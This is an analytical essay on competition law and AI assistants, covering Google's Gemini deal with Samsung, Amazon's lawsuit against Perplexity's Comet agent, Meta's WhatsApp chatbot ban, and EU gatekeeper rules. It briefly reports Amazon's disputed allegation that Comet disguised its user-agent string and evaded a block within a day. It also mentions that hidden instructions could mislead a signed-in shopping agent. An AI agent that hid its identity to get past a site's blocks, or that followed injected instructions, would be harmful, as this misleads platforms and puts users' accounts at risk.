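While the court was considering what to do about search, Google was already paying Samsung to place its assistant on phones. Their worldwide contract for Gemini began on January 1, 2025, and was to run for three years, then extend automatically for a fourth. To earn the payments on a new phone, Samsung had to install the Gemini app and make Gemini the assistant that opens when the owner holds down the side button or says "Hey Google". Google could also require Samsung to include Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the phone itself.

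Samsung received three kinds of payment: a fixed monthly sum that depended on how much people used Gemini, a payment for each phone activated, and a share of Gemini's income from advertising and subscriptions. These terms give a phone maker a direct reason to get people to use Gemini. The public version of the court's opinion omits the amounts.

The contract was less restrictive than Google's old search deals. Samsung could work with other AI companies, give them a different button or wake word, and leave the contract once a year. Perplexity had a weaker position in its deal with Motorola, which agreed to install the Perplexity app on new phones, but not on the home screen. Owners could not call it up with a wake word. Google had also given Motorola marketing money in 2024, which Motorola could not spend on promoting a competing assistant.

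The final judgment bars the Samsung contract from continuing in its original form in the United States, because the contract ran for more than a year and appears to have made payment for the side button depend on the wake word as well. Google could still buy both through separate one-year agreements. Samsung might well accept both, since Google can offer it money, a capable assistant and a long working relationship. The judgment lets OpenAI bid for the side button each year, and the outcome will depend partly on whether OpenAI is willing to pay.

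### ChatGPT's lead as an objection

Defaults had not decided which chatbot led the US market by the end of 2024. Google had Android, Chrome and the most popular search engine, and some Android phones came with Gemini installed. Yet OpenAI estimated in December 2024 that ChatGPT had about 85 percent of the US chatbot market, against 7 percent for Gemini and 3 percent for Claude, with Perplexity and Copilot sharing the rest. OpenAI had no phone, no browser and, until that month, no place on the iPhone outside its own app and website.

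These numbers show that a default is not necessary for success, but the exact shares are less reliable. OpenAI's estimate apparently left out Meta AI, which ranked ahead of Gemini in Google's estimate three months later. Google's list also included Grok with 75 million queries a day, DeepSeek with 50 million and Perplexity with 30 million. By that count, Gemini had about 8 percent of queries, either worldwide or in whatever area Google measured, so both companies' estimates put it far behind.

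But December 2024 was too early to test how much paid placement can help an assistant. The Samsung contract began the following month, and Google was still replacing its older Google Assistant with Gemini. ChatGPT was also a new kind of product, so people who wanted a chatbot had no default to keep. They had to look for one, and ChatGPT was the name they knew. A default should matter more once every phone comes with a competent assistant and the assistants differ little.

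The effect of a default also depends on the device. An economist who testified for Google said that most ChatGPT queries in the data he had seen came from desktop computers, where people can easily open a website. On a phone, the assistant that the side button opens is much quicker to reach than an app, and it may have access that an outside app lacks. A person who writes essays with ChatGPT on a laptop could still ask Gemini for directions while walking. If many people did this, Gemini would get many of the requests that lead to a purchase, even though ChatGPT would still have many users.

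Later figures fit this reply, at least in part. Comscore estimates that Gemini gained on ChatGPT in the first half of 2026. Placement on phones and in Chrome may have helped, but Google also released better models in that period, and nobody has separated the two effects. Researchers would get a much better answer from an experiment like the one with Bing, if they changed the assistant that the side button opens for some phone owners and not for others.

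ChatGPT's success means that defaults might now benefit OpenAI. The company with the most users can usually pay the most for a place on a phone, and OpenAI had the most chatbot users. The judgment limits only Google, so OpenAI could sign a five-year exclusive contract with a phone maker if no other law prevented it.

### The appeals and xAI's lawsuit

Google's case was still before the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia in early December 2026. Both sides had asked for a hearing as early as December 9. Google wants the court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. If it succeeds, the judgment, including the parts about AI, loses its legal basis. The government defends the finding in its 2026 brief and has cross-appealed because it won on the main question but did not get everything it wanted. If the cross-appeal succeeds, the case could go back to Mehta for stronger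 remedies. Until the appeals end, OpenAI and other companies have to decide how much to build on rights they might lose.

Elon Musk's companies X and xAI made a similar argument when they sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, in August 2025. They alleged that the agreement to put ChatGPT into Apple's software shut out Grok and other chatbots, and that it gave OpenAI requests from hundreds of millions of iPhones that it could use to improve its models. They also accused Apple of favoring ChatGPT in the App Store's rankings. Apple and OpenAI deny that the agreement is exclusive. Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the suit in autumn 2025, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

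Some facts from the Google case help xAI. The agreement includes payments based on revenue, as Google's search contracts did, and Turley's own testimony about distribution suggests that a place on the iPhone is valuable. The timing helps xAI less, because Apple began building ChatGPT into its devices in December 2024, when OpenAI already estimated its share at 85 percent and ChatGPT had more than 100 million users a day. The agreement cannot have caused that lead, so xAI would have to show that the agreement helped OpenAI keep it. That has become harder to argue since Apple based its new Siri models on Google's technology.

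## When platforms refuse access to an outside assistant

A single assistant has to use other companies' services, and some of those companies do not want it to. Walmart plans to allow Muse, Meta's shopping agent, but Amazon began blocking it in September 2026. Customers had given Muse permission to shop for them, but those who sent it to Amazon's website saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the store's conditions of use (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

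Whether a platform may turn away an assistant that acts with its user's permission depends partly on whether the platform is asking a court to keep the assistant out or the assistant's maker is asking a regulator to make the platform let it in. Even if a court refuses to ban an agent from Amazon, Amazon may still be free to block the agent with software. The main American case so far concerns the use of an anti-hacking law to keep an agent out. In Europe, regulators have used competition law and the Digital Markets Act to make Meta and Google let other companies' assistants in.

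### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes how the agent works in the court's opinion (Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*). When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. If the user is signed in, the agent works inside their password-protected account.

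Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that the company's AI products could not use its store. Much of the dispute concerns the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Comet's string did not show that an agent was active, so Amazon could not easily identify and block the agent's visits. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) accused it of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon also says that it put up a barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string to get around the block.

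Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. It argued that agents able to act inside customers' accounts put those customers at risk and must identify themselves. It wrote that a trespass is no more lawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying. It said Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon does compete with Perplexity, having launched its own agents in 2025.

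On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to send messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. On this reading, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the shop. The appeals court paused the injunction before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

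On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction, concluding that it is the user who enters Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The anti-hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization, and the Supreme Court has said that access means entering a computer system or a part of it. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send instructions, but only the browser on the user's machine exchanges data with Amazon's servers. The Assistant could not break the law either, because "whoever" refers to a person or a company and the Assistant is a tool.

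Amazon had already answered this argument by saying that Comet's agent differs from an ordinary browser because it decides for itself what to click, and that Perplexity's servers direct those decisions. The judges were not persuaded that sending instructions amounts to entering Amazon's computers. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal law in favor of the defendant. If Perplexity had broken this law, customers who asked Comet for help might have been guilty of aiding a crime, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended that.

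This reasoning depends on where the software runs. Google's Gemini Spark keeps working when its user's phone and laptop are off, so it presumably contacts websites from Google's own computers. A court could then find that Google "accesses" a shop's website, even if the user's request and the purchase were the same as they would be with software on the user's device. The Ninth Circuit also left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controls its agent closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers.

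McCarthy (2026), who had earlier called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort", welcomed the reversal in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to read the law narrowly. But the ruling does not give agents a right to access Amazon. The judges wrote that they were not creating a legal regime for agents, and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

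Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. The case is back in the district court, with no injunction in force.

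Contract law may suit Amazon better, because its customers have agreed to its conditions and a judge does not have to decide who "accessed" a computer. But enforcing that agreement would mean suing customers, which few shops want to do. Amazon can avoid this problem by blocking agents itself, as it did with Muse. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' sign-in details. Meta had said at the launch that such details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

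### Meta's ban on chatbots in WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT on WhatsApp as they would a friend. OpenAI and other companies reached users through the WhatsApp for Business API, an interface that connects a company's systems to WhatsApp so that it can, for instance, send customers order notifications. An assistant that uses this interface does not sign in to anyone's account, and the user starts the chat and decides what to reveal, so the security concerns are much smaller than in the Amazon case.

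On October 15, 2025, Meta announced new terms that barred other companies' general-purpose assistants from the interface. After the ban took effect on January 15, 2026, Meta AI was the only such assistant left, according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). Teresa Ribera, who oversees competition policy at the European Commission, listed ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller assistants Luzia and Poke among those affected. Meta defended the ban by saying that chatbots strained a system built for businesses to serve their customers, and that AI companies could reach people through app stores and their own websites.

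Before the ban took effect, both Italy's competition authority and its Brazilian counterpart, CADE, ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. The Italian authority issued its order in December 2025 while it investigated, and CADE issued a similar one in January 2026.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. In February it sent Meta a statement of objections, which formally sets out the case against a company. Meta let rival assistants back in on March 4 but charged them a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban, because competitors could not afford it. On June 9 it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 15, 2025.

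This was an interim measure, which the Commission can impose before it finishes an investigation if it finds an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives its reasons. WhatsApp appeared to have been dominant in consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023, and Meta had closed an interface that it had built for other companies and opened to them. Meta AI could win the market before a final decision. The Commission had used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

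The Commission's case is stronger because Meta used to let chatbots use the interface. Ribera pointed out that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing, without building anything new. A messaging company that had never let chatbots in would have a better argument that regulators were forcing it to build a service for its competitors. Meta's point about strain on its systems could justify a charge, but only one that bore some relation to the cost. Ribera said Meta had given no convincing justification at all, though she was speaking for the authority bringing the case.

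Meta said it would appeal the order, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys it, the Commission can fine the company up to 10 percent of its annual turnover. The Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

### What Google must open to rival assistants

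Under the Digital Markets Act, Google must already give other developers free and effective interoperability with Android features, and must share anonymized search data with rival search engines. The Act did not spell out how either duty applies to AI assistants, so on January 27, 2026, the European Commission opened two specification proceedings to set out in detail how Google has to comply. The Commission is not accusing Google of breaking the law in these proceedings, and they cannot lead to fines.

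Google had warned that more rules could compromise users' privacy and security. The Commission adopted both decisions on July 16. They are binding, but Google can challenge them in court.

According to BTW Media, the Android decision covers eleven features, including voice activation, information about what the user is doing, actions across apps, and AI models that run on the phone. A person could wake ChatGPT by voice, as people now do with "Hey Google", and have it book a ride in a taxi app. The assistant could also suggest replies in a chat or answer a question about a place its user had recently visited. About 60 percent of the EU's mobile users have Android phones. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) finds that assistants from companies other than Google have only restricted access to these features. Google must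 include most of the changes in Android 18 by August 1, 2027.

Apple cited security when it objected to giving rival assistants similar powers on the iPhone. For Android, the Commission is opening the features but requiring safeguards for privacy and device security. Nobody can judge yet how well the safeguards work, since Google has until next summer to build them.

The decision applies to Google and does not settle whether the taxi company has to accept the booking. The taxi company could still tell its customers not to use agents, as Amazon does. An assistant that acts across apps may therefore need cooperation from the companies that make the phone's operating system and every app it uses, and the Commission has dealt with only the operating system.

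The search decision gives eligible companies anonymized data on what people searched for, which results they saw and clicked, and how Google ranked those results. Chatbots that offer search are eligible. Uncertainty about this had made Google's earlier offer less useful to AI companies. Companies that receive the data may use it only to develop and improve search. Google can keep its algorithms secret and assess whether sharing with a particular company would create serious security or privacy risks. It must begin sharing in January 2027, at a price calculated with the Commission's formula.

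OpenAI could benefit from this decision and from Judge Mehta's judgment in the United States, which also requires Google to share search data. But the American judgment doesn't give outside assistants a comparable right to act inside Android apps. By late 2027, a German might be able to have ChatGPT order dinner through a food app on an Android phone, while an American with the same phone could do so only if Google allowed it.

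### The user's-delegate argument

Perplexity's case rests on the appealing idea that customers may either shop on Amazon themselves or appoint a helper to do it for them. If software can be that helper, a shop that accepts the customer seems to have no reason to refuse the software.

A customer's right to use an account comes with conditions, and the customer cannot give an assistant broader rights. If a theater sells each person at most four tickets, an assistant may not buy forty for one person. Some limits are unwritten because people are too slow to exceed them. For example, a shop may have no rule against checking a price 10,000 times a day because it has never needed one.

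People often have someone else act for them, as when an executive's assistant buys flights or a son orders groceries for his mother. But the other party sometimes has a good reason to insist on dealing with a particular person, as an examiner or a doctor does. Amazon compares agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits badly from the customer's side, because a Comet user already has an Amazon account and wants help using it. It fits better from Amazon's side, because an assistant that helps millions of people is also a new intermediary between them and the shop, and can influence which products they all see.

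The last premise is that the helper may be software. The Ninth Circuit went further and treated Comet's agent as a tool, so the customer was in effect shopping in person. Perplexity compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout. But Safari does not choose the product. An agent that does is exercising judgment, under instructions from a company with its own interests. The more the agent decides, the more it resembles a Perplexity employee on loan to the customer.

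Even if all three premises hold, they do not prove that a platform must admit the agent. The customer's permission is a strong reason not to treat the agent as an intruder or its maker as a hacker, but it does not oblige a shop to do business with everyone its customers might send. The European orders against Meta and Google depend on those companies' power, so a small shop that blocked the same assistants would not face such orders.

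Platforms give five main reasons for refusing, and some justify much less than a ban.

Security is the most serious reason to refuse access. Hidden instructions could mislead an agent that is signed in to an account, and the same flaw could affect every customer who uses that agent. But Amazon's evidence was thin, since only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Perplexity also said it had dealt with the problems. A shop could reduce the danger by letting agents fill a cart but asking the customer to approve the payment.

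Fraud is harder to detect when agents make the purchases, because an honest agent may behave like a thief with a stolen card. Shops look for stolen cards partly by watching for unusual behavior, such as going straight to an expensive item and paying in seconds. They need a reliable way to recognize agents and the customers behind them, which Walmart's registration system is supposed to provide. The risk of fraud is a good reason to make agents identify themselves, but a weak reason to exclude those that do.

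An agent that buys one pair of shoes probably puts little more load on a shop's servers than a person does. Agents that check thousands of prices every hour add much more load, and a shop can limit how often they visit or charge them for it.

Lost advertising revenue explains much of the conflict, because an agent can ignore the product placements that sellers buy from Amazon. Amazon argues that shoppers also lose, since agents bypass its personalized recommendations and may miss the best price. The Ninth Circuit considered the evidence of this harm weak and noted that customers had chosen to use the agent. A shop can reasonably want to protect its income, but its customers never agreed to look at its ads. If advertising keeps prices low, the shop could charge agents a fee and see whether users think the agents are worth the added cost.

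It remains unsettled who is liable when an agent makes a mistake. If an agent orders twelve blenders instead of two, the customer blames the agent, its maker blames the customer's instructions, and the shop has to pay for the returns. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions under other laws. Signed records of what the customer authorized would help, as would a contract between the shop and the agent's maker, but Amazon cannot negotiate such a contract if it does not know the agent is there.

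### Three hard cases

The five reasons apply very differently to a human personal shopper, a price-comparison bot and an agent that hides what it is.

| Platform's concern | Human personal shopper | Price-comparison bot | Agent that hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | One more person knows the password | Low if it reads only public pages | The shop cannot apply extra checks |
| Fraud | Much the same as with the customer | Low, because it buys nothing | Honest agents and thieves' software look alike |
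| Server load | Negligible | High if it checks many prices often | The shop cannot set a separate limit |
| Lost advertising | The shopper sees the ads | The bot ignores the ads | Advertisers may pay to show ads to software |
| Liability | The customer can hold the shopper responsible | Few purchases to dispute | Hard to establish who made a mistake |

A customer who gives a personal shopper the password to an Amazon account may be breaking the shop's rules, but few people would call the shopper a hacker. A shop that tolerates the shopper but blocks an agent that buys the same things needs to point to a relevant difference. The agent does differ in relevant ways: a company's servers direct it, one flaw can affect many accounts, and a million people can use it at once. These differences remain even when the customer has given permission, so the argument that the agent is the customer's delegate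 cannot resolve them.

A price-comparison bot can often read public pages without signing in, which gives it a stronger position under hacking law. In an earlier dispute between the data company hiQ and LinkedIn, the Ninth Circuit found that the public parts of websites "lack limitations on access", as quoted in IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. But many such bots have a weaker claim to be delegates, because they collect prices before anybody asks for them and so are not acting for a particular customer. A bot that looks up one blender because its user has just asked for it is fully a delegate, and it causes far less traffic.

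The agent that hides is the hardest of the three to defend. Its user may have given full permission, but the shop cannot tell it from a person and so cannot apply even reasonable rules for agents. Hiding also makes honest agents look more like fraudulent ones. Yet Amazon, which sells a rival product, is today likely to block an agent that identifies itself. A personal shopper would not have to say which agency sent them if the shop used the answer to turn away its competitors' staff.

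A duty to identify agents would be much easier to justify if shops could refuse them only for stated reasons, such as a security flaw or excessive traffic. American law currently imposes no general duty on agents to identify themselves or on shops to limit refusals in this way. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction even though Comet had not disclosed that it was using an agent, and Amazon remains free to block any agent it detects.

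## When an assistant counts as a gatekeeper

European regulators ordered Meta and Google to open WhatsApp and Android because of those companies' power over others. An assistant could gain similar power over the shops, newspapers and app developers that want to reach its users. People who ask whether ChatGPT is already a gatekeeper sometimes mean different things by the word.

### Gatekeepers, monopolists and designated firms

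In the ordinary sense, a gatekeeper is someone others have to go through to reach a person, like a receptionist who decides which callers may speak to the doctor. An assistant can be a gatekeeper even if it has very few users. If a runner asks only ChatGPT about shoes, a shop that ChatGPT never mentions has little chance of selling to that runner, even if nobody else in town uses ChatGPT.

A monopolist in US law is a company with the power to raise prices or shut out competitors in a particular market. A court usually defines the market by imagining that one company owns every product in it. If a small price rise would be unprofitable because too many customers would leave, the market is too narrow, and the court adds the products those customers would choose instead. For a free chatbot, the court would have to imagine a small drop in quality instead of a price rise. American courts rarely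 find monopoly power when a company's share is below 50 percent, and some require a much larger share.

ChatGPT's market share depends heavily on how a court defines the market. Comscore estimates that in June 2026 ChatGPT received half of the prompts that Americans sent to seven assistants. Its share is far smaller if the market includes search engines. Estimates by Google and OpenAI from around the start of 2025 imply that ChatGPT received about 13 percent of the queries sent to either it or Google. Either definition is defensible, because people use the two products for only some of the same tasks. A court might also define a separate market for each task and find that ChatGPT was minor in search but dominant in writing.

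A designated firm is one that a regulator has made subject to special duties. In the UK, the CMA can designate a firm only if it finds that the firm's power in a digital market is both substantial and entrenched, and that the firm is strategically important there. The assessment has to look at least five years ahead. The EU's Digital Markets Act relies mainly on numerical thresholds and does not require the Commission to define a market. Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com, became a gatekeeper under the Act in 2024 without a finding that it was a monopolist.

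### The Digital Markets Act's tests

EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)842* lists the ten kinds of "core platform service" that the Act covers: online intermediation services (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. The list does not name chatbots. The EU adopted the Act in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

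A company that offers one of these services is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it is large enough, has enough users and has had them for three years. It can still argue that its service is not an important gateway between businesses and customers. Companies had made this argument 15 times by April 2026, according to European Commission staff. The Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and opened investigations into the other five.

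The exceptions suggest what OpenAI might argue. The Commission left out Gmail and Outlook.com partly because email runs on open standards, so a shop can write to a Gmail user from any provider. OpenAI could say that its apps also use an open standard, MCP. But MCP only lets a shop connect to ChatGPT, and OpenAI still influences whether users see the shop. Apple Maps avoided designation in February 2026 partly because relatively few Europeans use it, as eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* explains. OpenAI could hardly claim that about ChatGPT. X, the social network, also avoided designation, although it was thought to meet the numerical thresholds, according to Agence Europe's *EU finally decides not to designate X as ‘gatekeeper’ under DMA*.

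The Commission can also designate a company that misses the thresholds, after a market investigation. In November 2025 it opened two such investigations, into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The Act also allows the Commission to impose a shorter set of duties on a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but will foreseeably gain one soon. That provision could suit a fast-growing assistant better than the three-year test.

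### Applying the tests to ChatGPT

| Test | Threshold | ChatGPT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of service | One of the ten on the list | Search engine in part; arguably also a virtual assistant | Probably met |
| Size of the company | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year | Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and $500 billion that October | Met |
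| Geographic reach | The same service in at least three EU countries | Available throughout the EU | Met |
| End users | 45 million a month in the EU | 185.6 million for search alone | Met |
| Business users | 10,000 a year in the EU | Depends on the kind of service | Met as a search engine; unknown as a virtual assistant |
| Durability | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years | Search fell short in 2024 | Not yet met as a search engine |

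OpenAI's user figures come from reports required by another EU law, the Digital Services Act, and cover only ChatGPT's search feature. Search Engine Land reports that the feature had 41.3 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the preceding period. The average rose to 120.4 million by the following autumn, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), and to about 159 million by April 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure, 185.6 million for the six months to September 30, 2026, or about four in ten people in the EU. OpenAI warns against using this number for purposes outside the Digital Services Act, and the two laws may count users differently. But the number is more than four times the threshold, so a different counting method would probably not change the result. Users outside the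 EU do not count toward the threshold, and they make up most of the more than 900 million people who OpenAI said in February 2026 were using ChatGPT every week.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of durability. Search clearly missed 45 million in 2024. It passed in 2025, because its average of 120.4 million over half the year would make a full-year average of 60.2 million even if nobody had used it in the other six months. By the same calculation, its 2026 average will be at least 92.8 million, so it has already passed for that year too. A third year above the threshold would be 2027. OpenAI would then have two months to notify the Commission, the Commission would have 45 working days to decide, and OpenAI, if designated a gatekeeper, would have six months to comply, so its duties would begin in late 2028.

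The answer could change if the Commission treated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant. The Act defines one as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. The law firm Hausfeld argues in *Regulating artificial intelligence* that this could include ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT fits the definition when it opens Booking.com's app or searches a user's Gmail, but not when it drafts a letter. Under this classification, all ChatGPT users might count, including those who never use search. OpenAI doesn't publish that number for the EU. If it was above 45 million in 2024, the third year will end this month, and OpenAI might have to notify the Commission early in 2027.

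The number of business users would then be the difficulty. The Act's annex, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, defines them differently for each kind of service. For a search engine, every business whose website is in the index counts, so a general search engine easily passes the threshold of 10,000. For a virtual assistant, only developers who offer software through it count. ChatGPT may have had too few of these developers in 2024, since OpenAI opened it to apps of the current kind in October 2025, unless businesses that built custom versions of ChatGPT also count.

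OpenAI has some control over how many business users ChatGPT has. Meta removed business users from Facebook Marketplace, and the European Commission dropped the service from its gatekeeper list after finding that fewer than 10,000 had been active in 2024. OpenAI could not easily do the same, because it needs other companies' apps to turn ChatGPT into a super-assistant.

The kind of service also determines the duties. As a search engine, ChatGPT would have to share data on searches and clicks with rival search engines. As a virtual assistant, it would have to give other developers access to the features that OpenAI's own services use.

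### What the European Commission has decided

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, such as assessing and reducing the risk that its service spreads illegal content, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI must also undergo independent audits and give outsiders access to data.

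The main legal doubt was whether a service that writes an answer instead of returning a list of links can be a search engine. The Commission decided that it can, but the designation covers only the part of ChatGPT "that retrieves, not the part that talks", as Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. She adds that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI the protection from liability that the law offers to services that host their users' material.

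The Commission's designation of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Services Act deals mainly with harm from online content and does not oblige OpenAI to treat Booking.com and Expedia equally. The two laws are easy to confuse because both use a threshold of 45 million users. In July, *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU's sights* (Bonini, 2026) reported that the Commission was considering both services as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. That was probably a mix-up, since the Commission designated both under the Digital Services Act a month later. The decision could still matter for competition, because the two laws define a search engine in nearly the same way. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that ChatGPT is a search engine under the Digital Services Act but not under the Digital Markets Act.

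The Commission had considered AI in its first review of the Digital Markets Act, published in April 2026. Many of those it consulted wanted strict enforcement of the existing rules. Many others wanted new ones, such as a separate category for AI models and chatbots, and some asked for a test period shorter than three years. A smaller group, including the gatekeepers, thought it was too early to intervene in a young and competitive market. ICLE, a research center that is often critical of such regulation, objected to a new category, arguing that AI is not a single service.

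The European Commission left the law and its thresholds unchanged. None of the 23 services it had designated was a virtual assistant, and no company had notified it of one that met the thresholds. In its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the Commission promised to assess whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants. It may also investigate whether to add a new category. The existing categories give it room to act, but the three-year test was designed for slower markets. ChatGPT's search feature, for example, grew from 11 million to 120 million EU users in about a year.

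### Why the UK left Gemini out

The CMA faced a similar question when it gave Google strategic market status in general search in October 2025. Google handled more than 90 percent of searches in the UK. The designation covered AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, and the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review.

A person in Leeds who asks AI Mode for a plumber is therefore using a service that the CMA can regulate under this designation, but a person who asks the Gemini app the same question is not. The CMA made this distinction because it had studied Google's power in search, and people also use Gemini to write, code and make images. The distinction has become harder to maintain because Google has since added shopping features to the Gemini app and agents to Search, and it can encourage people to move from one to the other. In the United States, Judge Mehta's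 judgment covers both, although it restricts only certain kinds of conduct.

### Power and rivalry in 2026

ChatGPT's size is the simplest evidence of its power. It can also remember earlier conversations and connect to a user's accounts, which makes a new assistant less useful at first. Businesses have begun to adapt to it too. Large retailers, for example, have connected their catalogs and apps to it.

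So far, though, these businesses do not seem to depend on ChatGPT. OpenAI gave up Instant Checkout after Walmart rejected it, and would have had less reason to do so if retailers could not do without ChatGPT. Small businesses without a famous name or app may depend on it more, because customers have fewer other ways to find them, but there is little public evidence on this.

Market shares are also changing quickly. By Comscore's estimate for early 2026, ChatGPT lost 20 percentage points of its US share in half a year, so its position is hard to call entrenched. However, Gemini gained 13 of those points, and Google is an established company. The other five assistants together rose from 13 to 20 percent.

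The market was still concentrated in June. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 points. ChatGPT and Gemini alone contributed 70² + 17² = 5,189 points in January and 50² + 30² = 3,400 in June. Comscore based these shares on the number of prompts, which is a poor guide to spending because a request for a joke counts the same as a hotel booking.

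Multi-homing, the use of several competing services side by side, reduces the power of each. It is easy with chatbots because many are free and a phone can hold several. In 2026, ChatGPT's search feature kept growing in the EU while Gemini grew worldwide, so many people may have added Gemini without giving up ChatGPT. However, these totals do not measure how many people use both, and some of Gemini's users may be new to chatbots.

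Whether an assistant is a gatekeeper also depends on what people use it for. Someone might ask ChatGPT and Gemini the same medical question but connect only one of them to a calendar and a bank card. A restaurant that wants a booking from that person has to go through the connected assistant. When each customer buys through only one assistant, businesses have to deal with all of them, which economists call a competitive bottleneck. Three assistants with a third of the market each could all be gatekeepers in this sense, although none would be a monopolist under US law. The Digital Markets Act can cover several gatekeepers in one market, as it already does with Apple and Google in phones.

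### A rival to Google and a possible successor

Judge Mehta's judgment and the Commission's July decision on search data both help ChatGPT compete with Google. If these measures work, OpenAI will have a better search product as well as the most widely used chatbot, and regulators might then have to restrain a company they helped to grow.

These aims are compatible, because a company can be a challenger in search and the leader among assistants. Regulators still have to decide when to stop treating it as a challenger. If they impose duties too soon, OpenAI has to spend money on compliance that it could have spent competing with Google. Google's history shows the danger of waiting. The US government sued more than a decade after Google came to dominate search, and the appeals are still unresolved.

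ChatGPT recently lost market share before any regulator limited its power, which is a reason for some patience with OpenAI. But most of that share went to Google, the company that the search remedies were supposed to restrain. If the trend continues, Gemini could become the next dominant assistant, and extra duties for OpenAI alone would then help the dominant company.

Regulators can reduce the risk by helping several challengers at once, as Mehta's data-sharing rules do. But those rules do not limit the size of companies that can receive Google's data, so OpenAI could remain eligible even if it came to dominate the assistant market.

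### Gemini inside Android and assistants under other brands

Google is already a gatekeeper for Android, Chrome and Search, so the Digital Markets Act can apply to Gemini without a separate designation. The European Commission's *DMA Review* distinguishes between AI services that are an integral part of an already designated service and those that are distinct. Gemini fits both descriptions, depending on how a person uses it. Someone who holds down the side button on an Android phone and asks Gemini to act in another app is using operating system features that Google must now open to competitors, but opening Gemini's website on a Mac doesn't involve Android.

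Microsoft let users reassign the Copilot key to other AI services because Windows is designated under the Digital Markets Act. In its resolution *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the European Parliament named Gemini, Siri, Copilot and Amazon's Rufus as examples of new gateways within designated services. It asked the Commission to examine whether gatekeepers use them to undermine competition, for example through default settings.

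This approach leaves out ChatGPT because OpenAI has no designated service that it could be part of. There is a good reason to treat ChatGPT differently, since OpenAI needs a phone maker's consent to put it behind the side button. That reason would be weaker if people mainly reached other apps through ChatGPT, whatever phone they had.

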